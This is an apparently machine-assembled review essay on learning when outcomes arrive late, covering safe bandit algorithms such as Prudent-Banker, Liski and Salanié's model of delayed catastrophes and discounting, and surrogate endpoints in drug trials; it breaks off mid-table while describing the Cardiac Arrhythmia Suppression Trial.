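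A learner can still learn when feedback is delayed. Its information is always a year old, but that year becomes a smaller share of the history over time, and a late result is as informative about its own round as a prompt one. This is also why researchers can adapt ordinary algorithms to delayed feedback while treating them as black boxes, as Joulani and colleagues did. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) develops a newer conversion for learners that choose from a continuous range of actions and receive each result labelled with its round.

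The same total delay raises regret more when it comes early than when it comes late. Xiang, Yang and Shen (2026), in *Beyond Peak Backlog*, compared two sequences in which $h$ results each arrive $h$ rounds late. If those results come from the opening rounds, as when someone tries a new treatment with slow side effects, the learner must act more than $h$ times without feedback, and its regret is at least proportional to $h$. If the delayed results come near the end, the learner has already found a good action, and its regret grows like $T^{2/3}$ for the well-behaved losses studied in the paper. With a million rounds and $h$ = 63,000, these rates give regret of 63,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second, leaving out constants.

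Xiang and colleagues also consider a learner that can follow only a limited number of pending outcomes and never observes the rest. A clinic that treats one new patient a week but can follow only 13 at a time will see about a quarter of the outcomes if each takes 52 weeks.

### Doing no worse than the baseline

A learner can have low regret over 1,000 weeks and still have a disastrous first year. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) therefore requires a second guarantee in addition to regret of order $\sqrt{T}+\sqrt{D}$. The learner's total expected loss should be at most slightly higher than a baseline policy's, no matter how long the learner runs or how late the results arrive.

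For most baselines, even without delay, a learner cannot both keep its total loss within a constant of the baseline's and learn to play the best arm. Suppose the baseline always plays arm 1, and the learner's total loss may exceed the baseline's by at most 1. If arm 2 is worse by 0.5 a round, the learner can play it only twice on average, however many rounds it runs. Two plays are too few to tell whether arm 2 is worse or better. So a learner that stays within the limit must also rarely play arm 2 when it is better by 0.5, and it then loses 0.5 in nearly every round. Tor Lattimore proved in 2015 that, in general, an algorithm with constant regret against one particular arm must, in the worst case, have regret proportional to $T$ against another.

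Müller and colleagues got around this in 2025, for bandits without delay, by assuming that the baseline plays every arm with at least some probability δ. A learner can then collect information about every arm by copying the baseline exactly, which adds no loss beyond the baseline's own. Prudent-Banker makes the same assumption.

### How Prudent-Banker works

In each round, the algorithm mixes the baseline's probabilities $x^c$ with those of a learner $\hat x_t$ that can handle delayed feedback:

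$$x_t=\alpha\,\hat x_t+(1-\alpha)\,x^c .$$

The learner's share $\alpha$ starts at $1/\hat R$, where $\hat R$ is an upper bound on the learner's own regret. Even if that regret reaches $\hat R$, the mixture falls behind the baseline by at most $\alpha\hat R=1$.

The share doubles only when the results so far show that the baseline is doing badly. Let $G_t$ be the amount by which the baseline's estimated total loss exceeds that of the best fixed alternative, counting only outcomes that have arrived. The algorithm doubles α when

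$$G_t>2\hat R+\hat\xi .$$

This argument ignores the slack $\hat\xi$ and assumes all the outcomes have arrived. If the baseline is more than $2\hat R$ behind the best alternative, and the learner is at most $\hat R$ behind that alternative, then the learner is at least $\hat R$ ahead of the baseline. The mixture has therefore gained at least $\alpha\hat R$ over the baseline, which is 1 in the first phase, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. By the time the mixture risks losing up to 8 in the fourth phase, it has already gained at least 7, so it ends up at most 1 behind the baseline.

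Delay breaks this argument because the pending outcomes may favour the baseline. The algorithm may double the learner's share because of a gain that disappears once those outcomes arrive. Hu and colleagues call this a "hidden debt", and the slack is large enough to cover the largest possible debt.

To calculate it, they first bound the effect of a single missing outcome. A bandit algorithm observes only the loss of the arm it played, so it divides that loss by the probability of playing the arm. For example, a loss of 0.8 on an arm with probability 0.1 counts as 8, and the arm's loss counts as 0 in rounds where the algorithm plays another arm. These estimates are right on average, but a single one can be very large. The baseline has at least half the weight in the mixture until the learner takes over completely, so every arm has a probability of at least $\delta/2$, and a missing outcome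 can shift the comparison by at most $2/\delta$.

Next comes the number of outcomes that can be missing at once. If $m$ are missing, the newest has been pending for at least one round, the one before it for at least two, and so on, so the total delay is at least $m(m+1)/2$. Solving for $m$ and multiplying by $2/\delta$ gives

$$\hat\xi=\frac{\sqrt{8\hat D+1}-1}{\delta}.$$

Here $\hat D$ is a guess at the total delay $D$, which isn't known in advance. The guess starts at 1. Whenever the accumulated delay exceeds it, the algorithm at least doubles the guess, discards its evidence and resets the learner's share to its starting value, which is now smaller. Each restart can add about one unit of loss against the baseline, but there are only about $\log_2 D$ restarts because the guess at least doubles each time.

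Hu and colleagues prove that the mixture's expected total loss exceeds the baseline's by at most a multiple of $\log D$, or by a constant if there is no delay. For 1,000 weekly decisions with a one-year delay, $D$ is 52,000, and counting the restarts in their proof gives an excess of about 17, where the largest possible loss in one week is 1. They state the regret against the best fixed arm as $(\sqrt{T}+\sqrt{D})/\sqrt{\delta}$, ignoring logarithms.

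### Weekly decisions and a one-year delay

Suppose there are two actions, one decision a week, a one-year delay and a baseline that plays each action at least 10% of the time. Evidence against the baseline builds up fastest if it plays the better action only 10% of the time and the other action causes a loss of 1 every week. The baseline then loses 0.9 a week more than always playing the better action would, the largest expected gap possible.

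The slack after $T$ weeks is about $\sqrt{8\times 52\,T}/0.1$, or $204\sqrt{T}$, which stays above $0.9\,T$ until week 51,400. The slack alone would therefore keep the algorithm from raising the learner's share for nearly a thousand years, even though the baseline is about as bad as it can be. The full threshold also includes $2\hat R$, and with the constants that Hu and colleagues give, the wait is about 4.3 million weeks.

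| What the evidence has to exceed | Weeks needed |
|---|---|
| Full threshold, printed constants | 4.3 million |
| Slack alone, printed formula | 51,400 |
| Slack for the 52 outcomes actually pending | 1,200 |
| $\sqrt{D/\delta}$ alone, no constants | 640 |

Until then, the algorithm almost always follows the baseline. For a run of 1,000 weeks with a total delay of 52,000, $\hat R$ is about 19,800, so the learner would control roughly one decision in 20,000 and would meet its guarantee relative to the baseline mainly by copying it.

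These figures reflect the proof's loose worst-case constants more than how fast anyone could learn in practice. The third row shows one place where the proof could be tighter. Its slack allows for the largest backlog that a given total delay could produce, which grows with $T$. But with one decision a week and a one-year delay, there are never more than 52 outcomes pending. At 20 units each, a slack of 1,040 would satisfy the same step of the proof, and the evidence could exceed it after about 23 years. That is still a long time, and the estimate leaves out $2\hat R$. Unless some earlier signal of harm can shorten the wait, the delay-proof guarantee is of little use for decisions made this slowly, though it is much more useful for a website that makes a million decisions a day.

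### The lower bound

Hu and colleagues also give a lower bound, which they say shows that no safe algorithm can improve on their rate. The argument compares two worlds, one where arm 2 is slightly worse than the other arms and one where it is slightly better. A learner that frequently plays arm 2 violates the baseline constraint in the first world, and a learner that rarely plays it has high regret in the second. Because feedback is delayed, the learner can't quickly find out which world it is in.

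Without delay, the upper and lower bounds do match. Müller and colleagues had proved that a safe algorithm must have regret of at least order $\sqrt{T/\delta}$, but their own algorithm was only known to achieve $\sqrt{T}/\delta$. Prudent-Banker closes that gap, which is a factor of about 3 when δ is 10% and about 32 when δ is 0.1%.

With delayed feedback, the detailed proof reaches the lower bound stated in its summary, $\sqrt{D/\delta}$, only when each delay lasts a single round, in which case $D$ equals $T$. The 640 weeks in the table come from that bound. For a fixed delay of 52 weeks, the same proof gives $\sqrt{T/\delta}$, which doesn't depend on the delay, so 640 weeks is not a proven minimum for this example. The proof of the upper bound also contains a term of order $\sqrt{D}/\delta$, which is larger than the stated $\sqrt{D/\delta}$. How much extra regret a safe learner must accept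 when delays are long is still an open question.

### The simulations

The experiments use a simulated bandit with 100 arms and 50,000 rounds. The rounds are divided into 500 blocks, and the arms' average losses change with each block. The baseline puts 90.1% of its probability on the arm with the lowest total loss over the whole run and 0.1% on each of the others. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could build such a baseline in advance.

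Prudent-Banker was compared with two algorithms that guarantee at least a set fraction of a default arm's reward. Conservative-UCB stayed closest to the best arm, but that arm was its default. Safe-EXP3-IX did much worse, and Prudent-Banker came in between. Prudent-Banker was mostly behind its own baseline when delayed results arrived one round late, and mostly ahead when a few delays were much longer than the rest.

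This is a mild test of delay. Only about 3% of results arrived late, and the delays in the hardest run totaled 3,927 rounds, whereas a 52-round delay on every decision would have totaled 2.6 million.

The simulations also can't have used the printed threshold. With 100 arms and δ = 0.001, the threshold starts at about 94,000. The baseline's measured shortfall can grow by only about 1 per round, so it could not have gone much above 50,000 during the run. The learner's share should therefore have stayed at or below 1 in 46,000, but Hu and colleagues report that it rose to 1. Presumably the program used a much lower threshold. If so, the plots show how the general method behaves but don't show how the algorithm with the proven guarantee behaves.

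### A baseline that tries everything

Hu and colleagues give a standard medical treatment, a compliant control rule and a conservative investment strategy as examples of a trusted baseline. None of these normally includes a random choice among all the alternatives. For example, a doctor who follows standard practice doesn't give an untested drug to randomly chosen patients, but would have to for the theory to apply.

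This is unacceptable for irreversible harm. With weekly decisions, a baseline that plays every action at least 10% of the time will play the worst one about five times before the first outcome arrives a year later. The chance that it avoids the action for the whole year is 0.4%. If the action kills, several people will probably have died before anyone can know, and the loss measured by the safety guarantee will not exceed the baseline's, because the baseline would have killed as many.

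Making δ smaller reduces this harm but lengthens the wait. If the baseline plays the dangerous action 0.1% of the time, it does so about once in 19 years. But the slack is proportional to $1/\delta$, and the time needed to exceed it is proportional to $1/\delta^2$, so the wait grows from 51,400 weeks to about 417 million.

The guarantee is also relative to the baseline, so if the baseline does a lot of harm, the learner may do as much. Because the guarantee concerns total loss, gains in early phases can offset losses in later ones, and the people who benefit may not be the people who suffer. A harm limit at every step, such as the one Dragazis and Pacchiano put on each round's realised cost, doesn't let early gains offset later harm. Using a single loss also lets the learner offset more harm with more benefit. Hu and colleagues also assume that the losses are fixed in advance and don't depend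 on what the learner does. This assumption would fail for an infectious disease, for example, where one bad decision can harm people who arrive later.

A weaker guarantee allows much more exploration. Suppose the learner only has to earn at least 90% of what the baseline would have earned, and it knows the baseline's average reward. The version of Safe-EXP3-IX that Hu and colleagues ran gives an exploratory action no credit until its result arrives. A learner that counts all its pending exploration as worth nothing can still explore in one week out of ten from the start. The guarantee holds however long the delay, provided that an action's reward is never below zero. But as Hu and colleagues point out about this kind of guarantee, the learner may keep losing 10% of the baseline's reward forever.

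### When the constraint cost itself is late

Much of the work on constrained bandits assumes that the learner observes harm promptly. In *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), for example, the learner sees the chosen arm's constraint violation at the end of the same round. *Budgeted Recommendation with Delayed Feedback* (Liu and Maghsudi, 2024) combines a limit with delay, but the limit is on spending, the learner knows each action's price beforehand, and only the rewards are late. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* deals with late safety violations in machines, where communication or slow actuators cause the delay, and recommends a backup controller that can override the learned one.

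*Rectified Pessimistic-Optimistic Learning for Stochastic Continuum-armed Bandit with Constraints* (Guo, Zhu and Liu, 2022) handles late constraint costs. Its learner waits at most $m$ rounds for a result and records a zero if none arrives. If a share $\rho$ of results arrives in time, both regret and total violation grow roughly like $(\sqrt{T}+m)/\rho$. Actions below the limit don't offset those above it in the total violation. Recording zeros works because the harm limit is set at zero, so missing results move the average recorded constraint cost towards the limit but never past it.

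The method allows violations while it learns. Guo and colleagues call its estimate of harm pessimistic, but they compute it by subtracting the margin for uncertainty, as an optimistic learner does. They also draw the delays from one distribution, whatever the outcome. If harmful outcomes take longer to appear than harmless ones, as in the radiotherapy trials, more harmful outcomes miss the deadline and are counted as zeros, so the action looks safer than it is.

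More recently, Abdullah and colleagues studied limits that change over time, and decisions whose effects are spread over the next $m$ rounds. The full effect of such a decision is known only after those rounds have passed, so they treat the problem as one of delay. Total violation grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, again without letting safe rounds cancel out violations. However, their learner receives the slope of the loss and of the constraint at the point it chose, which shows which direction would have been safer, while a bandit learner receives only a single number. Their regret bound also has a factor of $(m+1)^{3/2}$, which is 386 for $m$ = 52, although part of that comes from using predictions.

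None of these methods keeps every action under a harm limit while harm outcomes are pending. In a stochastic bandit with a known safe arm, a learner can do this simply by counting only the outcomes that have arrived. In the earlier example, the learner may play an untested arm in about 16% of rounds without breaking a limit of 0.2. At one decision a week, it needs about 633 weeks to play that arm 100 times, and with a one-year delay, all 100 outcomes are in after about 685 weeks. The limit holds throughout because the learner plays the untested arm rarely enough, whatever the results. This works only if the harm rate doesn't change over time and every outcome has the same observation window. If the learner counts results as they come in, and harmless ones come in first, its average harm estimate will be too low however many results it collects.

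## When past experiments may already have caused a catastrophe

A bandit learner can take an action 100 times and collect 100 results, but a government managing an epidemic or its contribution to climate change has only one system to experiment on. The regret bounds for late feedback are little help here, because they add up losses over many rounds and a catastrophe may happen only once. Until it happens, the only evidence is that nothing has gone wrong yet. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2026), Liski and Salanié ask how much a planner should conclude from that evidence and what it should do next.

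In Liski and Salanié's model, a planner controls a *stock*, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere or the number of infected people. Raising the stock brings benefits, but if it ever exceeds some threshold, a catastrophe will follow after a random delay. The planner doesn't know where the threshold is and can't tell when the stock has crossed it. Lowering the stock afterwards doesn't cancel the catastrophe, but may make it less harmful. Liski and Salanié compare this to skating on thin ice, though the skater in their model can't hear the ice crack. After the first crack the ice is going to break, but a skater who turns back will be closer to the shore when it does.

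### The legacy of the past

Liski and Salanié define the *legacy of the past* as the probability, given that no catastrophe has occurred so far, that past actions have already triggered one. Let $F(Q)$ be the planner's initial probability that the threshold lies below $Q$, let $\bar Q_t$ be the highest stock up to time $t$, and let $T(S)$ be the time at which the stock passed level $S$. The delay has an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda$, so its mean is $1/\lambda$. The probability of reaching time $t$ without a catastrophe is then

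$$p_t=1-F(\bar Q_t)+\int_{S<\bar Q_t}e^{-\lambda(t-T(S))}\,dF(S).$$

The term $1-F(\bar Q_t)$ is the probability that the stock has never crossed the threshold. The integral is the probability that it has, but that the catastrophe is still pending. The legacy is the pending part's share of the total:

$$\pi_t=\frac{\int_{S<\bar Q_t}e^{-\lambda(t-T(S))}\,dF(S)}{p_t}=1-\frac{1-F(\bar Q_t)}{p_t}.$$

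Suppose the planner raises the stock in one step, across levels that had a 20% chance of containing the threshold, and the mean delay is 10 years. The legacy is 20% at first. After five quiet years, the pending part has shrunk from 0.2 to $0.2e^{-0.5}$, or 0.121, so the legacy is 0.121/(0.8 + 0.121), about 13%. After 20 quiet years it is about 3.3%. This is the same calculation as giving a trial patient partial credit for unfinished follow-up, except that here follow-up has no fixed end, so the legacy approaches zero but never reaches it.

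The legacy depends on the speed of past increases as well as their size. It would be about 10% today if the planner had crossed the same levels at a steady pace over the last 20 years, and 20% if the whole increase had happened just now. Two planners with the same stock and the same record high can therefore have good reasons to act differently.

The legacy also gives the immediate risk of a catastrophe, which is $\lambda\pi_t$ per unit of time. In the example, this is 2% a year just after the step and 0.33% a year two decades later. If the planner keeps experimenting, each new step adds risk while the risk from earlier steps fades. Liski and Salanié (2025), in a working paper with the same title, show how the legacy then changes. Suppose each year's new levels have a 1% chance of containing the threshold, given that no lower level contains it. With a mean delay of 10 years, the legacy settles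 at 10%. With 50 years it settles at 50%, and with 100 years or more it rises towards certainty, although the planner never takes more than a 1% risk in any year.

### Two older approaches

Economists had mostly modelled catastrophes in one of two ways, and Liski and Salanié show that each corresponds to an extreme value of the legacy.

In the *hazard-rate* approach, the chance of a catastrophe in the next year depends only on the current stock. The past is irrelevant, and surviving teaches the planner nothing. Liski and Salanié interpret this as a legacy of one: the catastrophe is on its way, and the planner can only prepare for it. (Many of these models also let a lower stock slow its arrival, which theirs doesn't.)

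In the *unknown-threshold* approach, the catastrophe occurs as soon as the stock crosses the threshold. The legacy is always zero, because survival proves that every level tried so far is safe. Murray Kemp's 1976 problem of eating a cake of unknown size is an early example. Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel showed in 1994 that, over a range of stocks, a planner in this position should keep the stock where it is. Going higher isn't worth the risk, and there is no reason to retreat from a level that has proved safe.

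The second argument fails when the catastrophe is delayed. A planner that stops raising the stock may already have caused a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, and it can become more confident that it hasn't only as more years pass without one.

### When to stop

Once the planner stops and holds the stock at $Q$, its expected payoff is the value of a stable stock forever, minus $\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\rho}\,\pi D(Q)$. Here $D(Q)$ is the damage from a catastrophe that arrives when the stock is $Q$, and $\rho$ is the discount rate, which sets how much less later payoffs count. The fraction discounts the damage because it arrives later.

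A small further increase raises the expected damage in two ways. It might trigger a catastrophe that wasn't already pending, and it makes a pending one worse. The planner should stop when the benefit no longer exceeds these two costs:

$$\nu(Q)=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\rho}\Big[(1-\pi)\,h(Q)\,D(Q)+\pi\,D'(Q)\Big].$$

On the left, $\nu(Q)$ is the net benefit of one more unit of stock if there were no catastrophes, including the immediate gain and any ordinary later effects of the higher stock. On the right, $h(Q)$ is the chance that the next unit contains the threshold, given that no lower level does. It multiplies the whole damage $D$, with weight $1-\pi$ because the same catastrophe can't be triggered twice. $D'(Q)$ has weight $\pi$ because it is the extra damage that one more unit adds to a catastrophe already on its way.

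For example, suppose the damage is 100, the next unit has a 2% chance of containing the threshold, the mean delay is 20 years and the discount rate is 3%. The table shows the expected loss from one more unit when that unit adds 0.5 or 4 to the damage.

| Legacy | Cost if the unit adds 0.5 to the damage | Cost if it adds 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 1.06 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 1.88 |
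| 100% | 0.31 | 2.50 |

If a unit is worth 1, a planner with no legacy should stop in both cases. In the middle column, however, the unit becomes worth taking once the legacy exceeds about 27%. In the right-hand column, a higher legacy makes the unit even less worth taking.

Liski and Salanié build their two theorems on this contrast. They call the stock at which the condition holds with $\pi=0$ the experimentation target, $Q^E$, and the stock at which it holds with $\pi=1$ the damage target, $Q^D$. Which theorem applies depends on which target is lower.

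### Fatalism when retreat doesn't help

If a catastrophe would do much the same damage whatever the stock was when it came, $Q^E$ is below $Q^D$. Liski and Salanié prove that in this case a planner starting from a low stock should never reduce it. The planner should raise the stock to some level between the two targets and hold it there. That level is higher when the legacy at the stopping point is higher, because a planner that thinks the catastrophe is probably coming anyway has less to gain from caution and so takes the benefits available before then.

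One example is an epidemic in which too many infections may cause society or the health system to break down, on average five years later. The breakdown permanently cuts output by 5% and doubles the death rate. In the model's units, a planner with no legacy would stop at 50 infections, and one certain that a breakdown was coming would aim for 110. At 50 infections, about five-sixths of the damage from a breakdown is lost output, which fewer infections would not reduce.

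The theorem links the final stock to the legacy at the moment of stopping, and that legacy depends partly on the planner's own choices. It is harder to prove that a worse *inherited* legacy leads to more experimentation. Liski and Salanié show this by simulation for the epidemic and prove it for a simple carbon budget model, where the catastrophe follows if total emissions exceed an unknown amount. In that model, there is a critical legacy above which the best policy is to emit at the maximum rate forever, which makes the catastrophe certain.

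Fatalism can also spread from one country to another. In the 2025 working paper, two countries share the legacy of their combined emissions. For intermediate values of the legacy, both countries stop at once in one equilibrium and emit forever in another. If one country commits to stopping, the other does best to stop too, because there is then a future worth protecting.

### Retreating and resuming

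When the damage rises steeply with the stock, $Q^D$ is below $Q^E$. The planner then responds to a high legacy by lowering the stock, so that the catastrophe will do less harm if it comes. While the stock is down, the planner runs no new experiments, so the legacy falls with each year that passes without a catastrophe. Eventually the planner is confident enough to raise the stock again.

Liski and Salanié prove that the long-run stock in this case doesn't depend on the legacy, provided that the optimal path stays below certain upper bounds. If the stock has already been above $Q^E$, the planner returns it to its previous record and goes no further. This isn't a new experiment, because the stock has already crossed any threshold below the record. If the record is below $Q^E$, the planner eventually tries new levels until the stock reaches $Q^E$.

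A second epidemic simulation starts at 230 infections, which would be the right long-run level if breakdowns were impossible. With any legacy above zero, the planner begins with a complete lockdown and later relaxes it. A higher legacy makes the lockdown longer, but infections return to 230 in every case.

Suppose that, in the carbon-budget model, the earlier step has a 20% chance of having crossed the threshold, the mean delay is 10 years and the discount rate is 3%. A unit of emissions is worth 1, and each unit still in the stock when the catastrophe comes adds 10 to the damage. Under Liski and Salanié's rule for this model, the planner lowers the stock for about five years, until the legacy falls to 13%, and then starts raising it again.

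That rule ends the retreat too soon. A unit that the planner takes back in year 5 is worth 1. If the planner waits until year 10, the unit is worth only 0.82 in expectation, because of discounting and because the catastrophe may come first. But waiting is still better, because it also avoids about 0.48 of expected damage. The printed rule compares the damage avoided with the loss from giving up a unit permanently, although the planner gives it up only temporarily. Each year that a unit stays out of the stock avoids expected damage of $10\lambda\pi$ and loses $\rho+\lambda\pi$ in value. The two are equal at a legacy of 3.3%, which the planner reaches after about 20 quiet years. If the planner could move the stock quickly, it should keep the stock low until then. With this correction, the planner still retreats and returns, but the retreat lasts about four times as long.

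Delay can also make it optimal to pause a search for something good. In the 2025 working paper, Liski and Salanié apply the same mathematics to a research programme whose successes take years to recognise. As the programme goes on, it becomes more likely that past work has already solved the problem and that further work would duplicate it, so the programme should then pause. If no success appears, that likelihood falls and work should probably resume, although Liski and Salanié leave the details of the cycle to future research.

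Liski and Salanié also suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden had milder Covid-19 policies than Finland and Norway, despite similar values and health systems. On this account, Sweden acted as if the catastrophe was already under way, while its neighbours thought they could still prevent it. This doesn't fit either theorem well. Countries with the same values should fall under the same theorem. Where fatalism is optimal, different legacies should lead to different long-run infection levels, yet the paper cites evidence that exposure and excess deaths ended up similar. Where long-run levels converge, the country with the higher legacy should have the stricter lockdown, so Sweden's milder policies would imply a lower legacy, contrary to the paper's explanation.

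### Discounting late harm

If a catastrophe arrives after a delay of $\tau$ years, discounting multiplies its damage by $e^{-\rho\tau}$. Averaging over an exponential delay gives the fraction in the stopping condition:

$$\int_0^\infty \lambda e^{-\lambda\tau}e^{-\rho\tau}\,d\tau=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\rho}.$$

At a 3% discount rate, this is about 0.63 for a mean delay of 20 years and 0.25 for 100 years. So when the delay is longer, the planner gives less weight to the harm and takes longer to find out about it.

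| Mean delay | Weight on the damage at 3% | Weight at 0.1% | Legacy after 20 quiet years, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.77 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 20 years | 0.63 | 0.98 | 8.4% |
| 100 years | 0.25 | 0.91 | 17.0% |

One view is that the lower weight is a valid reason to experiment. Liski and Salanié (2019), in an early draft of *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*, describe the planner as living on "borrowed time". The skater gets to skate for longer before the ice breaks, and a society that will lose something in 100 years has the use of it until then. Delay may also leave time to find a remedy, such as a vaccine.

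The objection to discounting delayed harm is that the people who benefit from the delay are often not the people who are later harmed. The DES daughters are an example. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a planner in 1950 would have given a cancer 20 years away a little over half the weight of an immediate one, though it would be just as bad for the person who had it. The economist Frank Ramsey called this kind of discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928. The 2006 Stern Review of the economics of climate change discounted wellbeing itself at 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive to experience it. William Nordhaus, who preferred a rate closer to what people's saving behaviour implies, used 1.5%.

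The objection to discounting delayed harm seems right when the harm falls on other people. The model can include the real advantages of delay directly. If a vaccine may arrive first, the expected damage is lower, and if people enjoy extra years of benefit, those years already count as benefits. Any further discount needs a separate justification, and a general preference for having good things sooner is a poor justification for imposing a cancer on someone else.

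For permanent harm, though, most of the disagreement comes from how much the later years of the loss count. Suppose the catastrophe causes a loss of 50 a year forever and has a mean delay of 100 years. Its expected discounted damage is about 417 at a 3% discount rate and about 45,500 at 0.1%, a ratio of 109. The weight for delay accounts for a factor of 3.6, and adding up the years of loss after the catastrophe begins accounts for the other factor of 30.

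### Optimal is not the same as safe

The planner in this model has no limit on harm. It combines benefits and damage into a single payoff, so making a catastrophe certain can be optimal. Safe exploration would need a separate limit on the risk. The legacy may seem a natural quantity to limit because it describes the danger the planner faces now.

A limit on the legacy alone would be weak. Suppose the legacy must never exceed 20%. The planner takes the 20% step from the earlier example and waits 20 years, by which time the legacy is 3.3%. The rule now permits another step, with a 17% chance of crossing the threshold. If the planner repeats this every 20 years, it takes its fifth step 80 years after the first. At the outset, the chance that one of these five steps will cross the threshold is 63%, even though the planner obeys the rule throughout. Limiting $F(\bar Q_t)$, the initial probability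 of ever crossing, to 20% would have allowed only the first step.

### Planners who cannot see the past

To calculate the legacy, a planner needs to know how the stock reached its current level. Guillouet and Martimort (2024), in *Acting in the Darkness*, study later decision-makers who lack this knowledge. In their model, crossing an unknown tipping point raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe, which would end all further benefits. Nobody can lower the stock or reduce the damage from a catastrophe, so a decision-maker who thinks the tipping point has probably been crossed should act more freely, as in the fatalistic case above.

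They treat society as a series of decision-makers, each briefly in charge and choosing an action based on the stock. If each decision-maker can see any departure from the plan by earlier ones, together they can follow the optimal path. If they can't, later decision-makers don't become more pessimistic after an unexpected burst of activity, and actions are then lower than optimal. Low actions make it seem unlikely that the tipping point has passed, and that belief justifies continued caution.

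Guillouet and Martimort offer this as a foundation for the *precautionary principle*, the idea that decision-makers should act cautiously unless they know the consequences of their actions. It is an awkward foundation, because the caution is a mistake. The abstract of another version, *Acting in the Darkness*, adds that the mistake does society little harm. The result also depends on retreat being useless. In Liski and Salanié's other case, a planner that didn't know about a recent surge would be too bold, because it would underestimate the legacy and fail to retreat.

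The abstract of the revised paper, *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026), concentrates on the optimal path and no longer mentions the precautionary principle. *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026), a separate article, gives an argument more favourable to the principle. Constitutions can't specify the right action for every situation, so they delegate decisions to people who see the current stock but have biased beliefs. Capping early actions limits the harm those people can do, and can leave society better off. Precaution here is a rule that corrects mistakes, which is closer to how its supporters defend it.

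### How much a quiet year proves

All these results assume the planner knows how long catastrophes take. Liski and Salanié use an exponential delay to keep the problem tractable. This delay is *memoryless*, which means a pending catastrophe is as likely to occur in its first year as in its fiftieth. Every quiet year, including the first, therefore lowers the estimated chance that a catastrophe is pending. If the harm actually takes at least 15 years to appear, ten quiet years are no evidence of safety. The legacy in the 20% example would still be 20%, but the formula would give 8.4%.

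The planner also has to use the right mean delay. Suppose the mean is equally likely to be 10 years or 100. After 50 quiet years, the legacy is about 7%, compared with 0.2% if the planner knew that the mean was 10, because 50 quiet years almost rule out a fast catastrophe but are much weaker evidence against a slow one. For a system that nobody has pushed this far before, it is hard to see how anyone could know the delay reliably.

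The model also assumes that everyone will notice the catastrophe when it comes. That is reasonable for a collapsed health system, but much less so for delayed cancers like the ones DES caused. If there were a 50% chance that nobody would ever recognise the harm, the legacy in the 20% example would level off at about 11%, however many years passed without a recognised catastrophe.

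## Drugs approved on early measurements

The learners and planners described so far have had to wait for the harm itself, which can take years, or centuries if they make only one decision a week. Doctors often shorten the wait by using a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement used in place of a later outcome that matters, such as blood pressure in place of heart attacks or tumour size in place of survival. But the surrogate may not be a valid measure of the later outcome.

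Surrogates also make trials much smaller. Suppose a drug lowers the one-year risk of death after a heart attack from 3.5% to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a trial needs about 4,600 patients in each group and a year of follow-up. If the same drug cuts the share of patients with frequent extra heartbeats from 75% to 25%, a trial needs only about 20 patients in each group and about a day of heart monitoring to have the same chance of detecting that effect.

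*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives two examples. The FDA approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose. Results two years later showed that it also reduced deaths from cardiovascular disease. The agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced plaque in the brain, but later results showed no effect on how patients fared, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

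### Prentice's condition

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for calling a measurement a surrogate. Once we know the surrogate, the treatment must tell us nothing more about the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, writes this as

$$\lambda_T\{t;\,S(t),\,x\}=\lambda_T\{t;\,S(t)\}.$$

Here $x$ is the treatment, $S(t)$ is the history of the surrogate up to time $t$, and $\lambda_T$ is the death rate at time $t$ among patients still alive. Two patients with the same surrogate history must therefore face the same risk, whichever treatment they took. Prentice also requires the surrogate to predict the outcome, because otherwise any irrelevant measurement would qualify when a treatment had no effect on survival.

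The overall death rate is an average of the rates for each surrogate history, weighted by how common each history is. Under Prentice's condition, a treatment can change only these weights, so a treatment that has no effect on the surrogate can't change the overall death rate.

Whether the condition holds depends on the treatment as well as the measurement. Prentice notes that blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Tumour shrinkage fails as a surrogate for survival if a cancer drug has life-threatening side effects, because these can kill patients even when the tumour shrinks.

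Even a sensible-looking surrogate may be hard to define. Prentice considered using "advanced" breast cancer in place of death to evaluate screening programmes. The definition has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out rarely kill, but narrow enough that a woman with advanced cancer faces the same risk of death whether or not screening found it. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general, and cited a large trial that reduced blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected fall in deaths from heart disease.

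### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Survivors with these beats are more likely to die suddenly. The beats could plausibly cause these deaths because, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, they can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver instead of pumping. So it seemed that drugs which suppressed the extra beats would save lives.

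The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored a trial to find out. Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 centres, with 4,400 patients planned, according to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, Veeva's copy of the registry record. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes the patients as having survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. They had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none.

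Before randomising anyone, the investigators looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats, choosing from encainide, flecainide and moricizine. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase. Heart recordings showed that a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and the investigators then randomly assigned these patients to active drug or placebo. The trial was a direct test of the theory because every patient who received a drug in the randomised phase had a surrogate that had already improved.

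Of the 1,727 patients, 272 were in the comparison of moricizine with placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these results for the other two drugs after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
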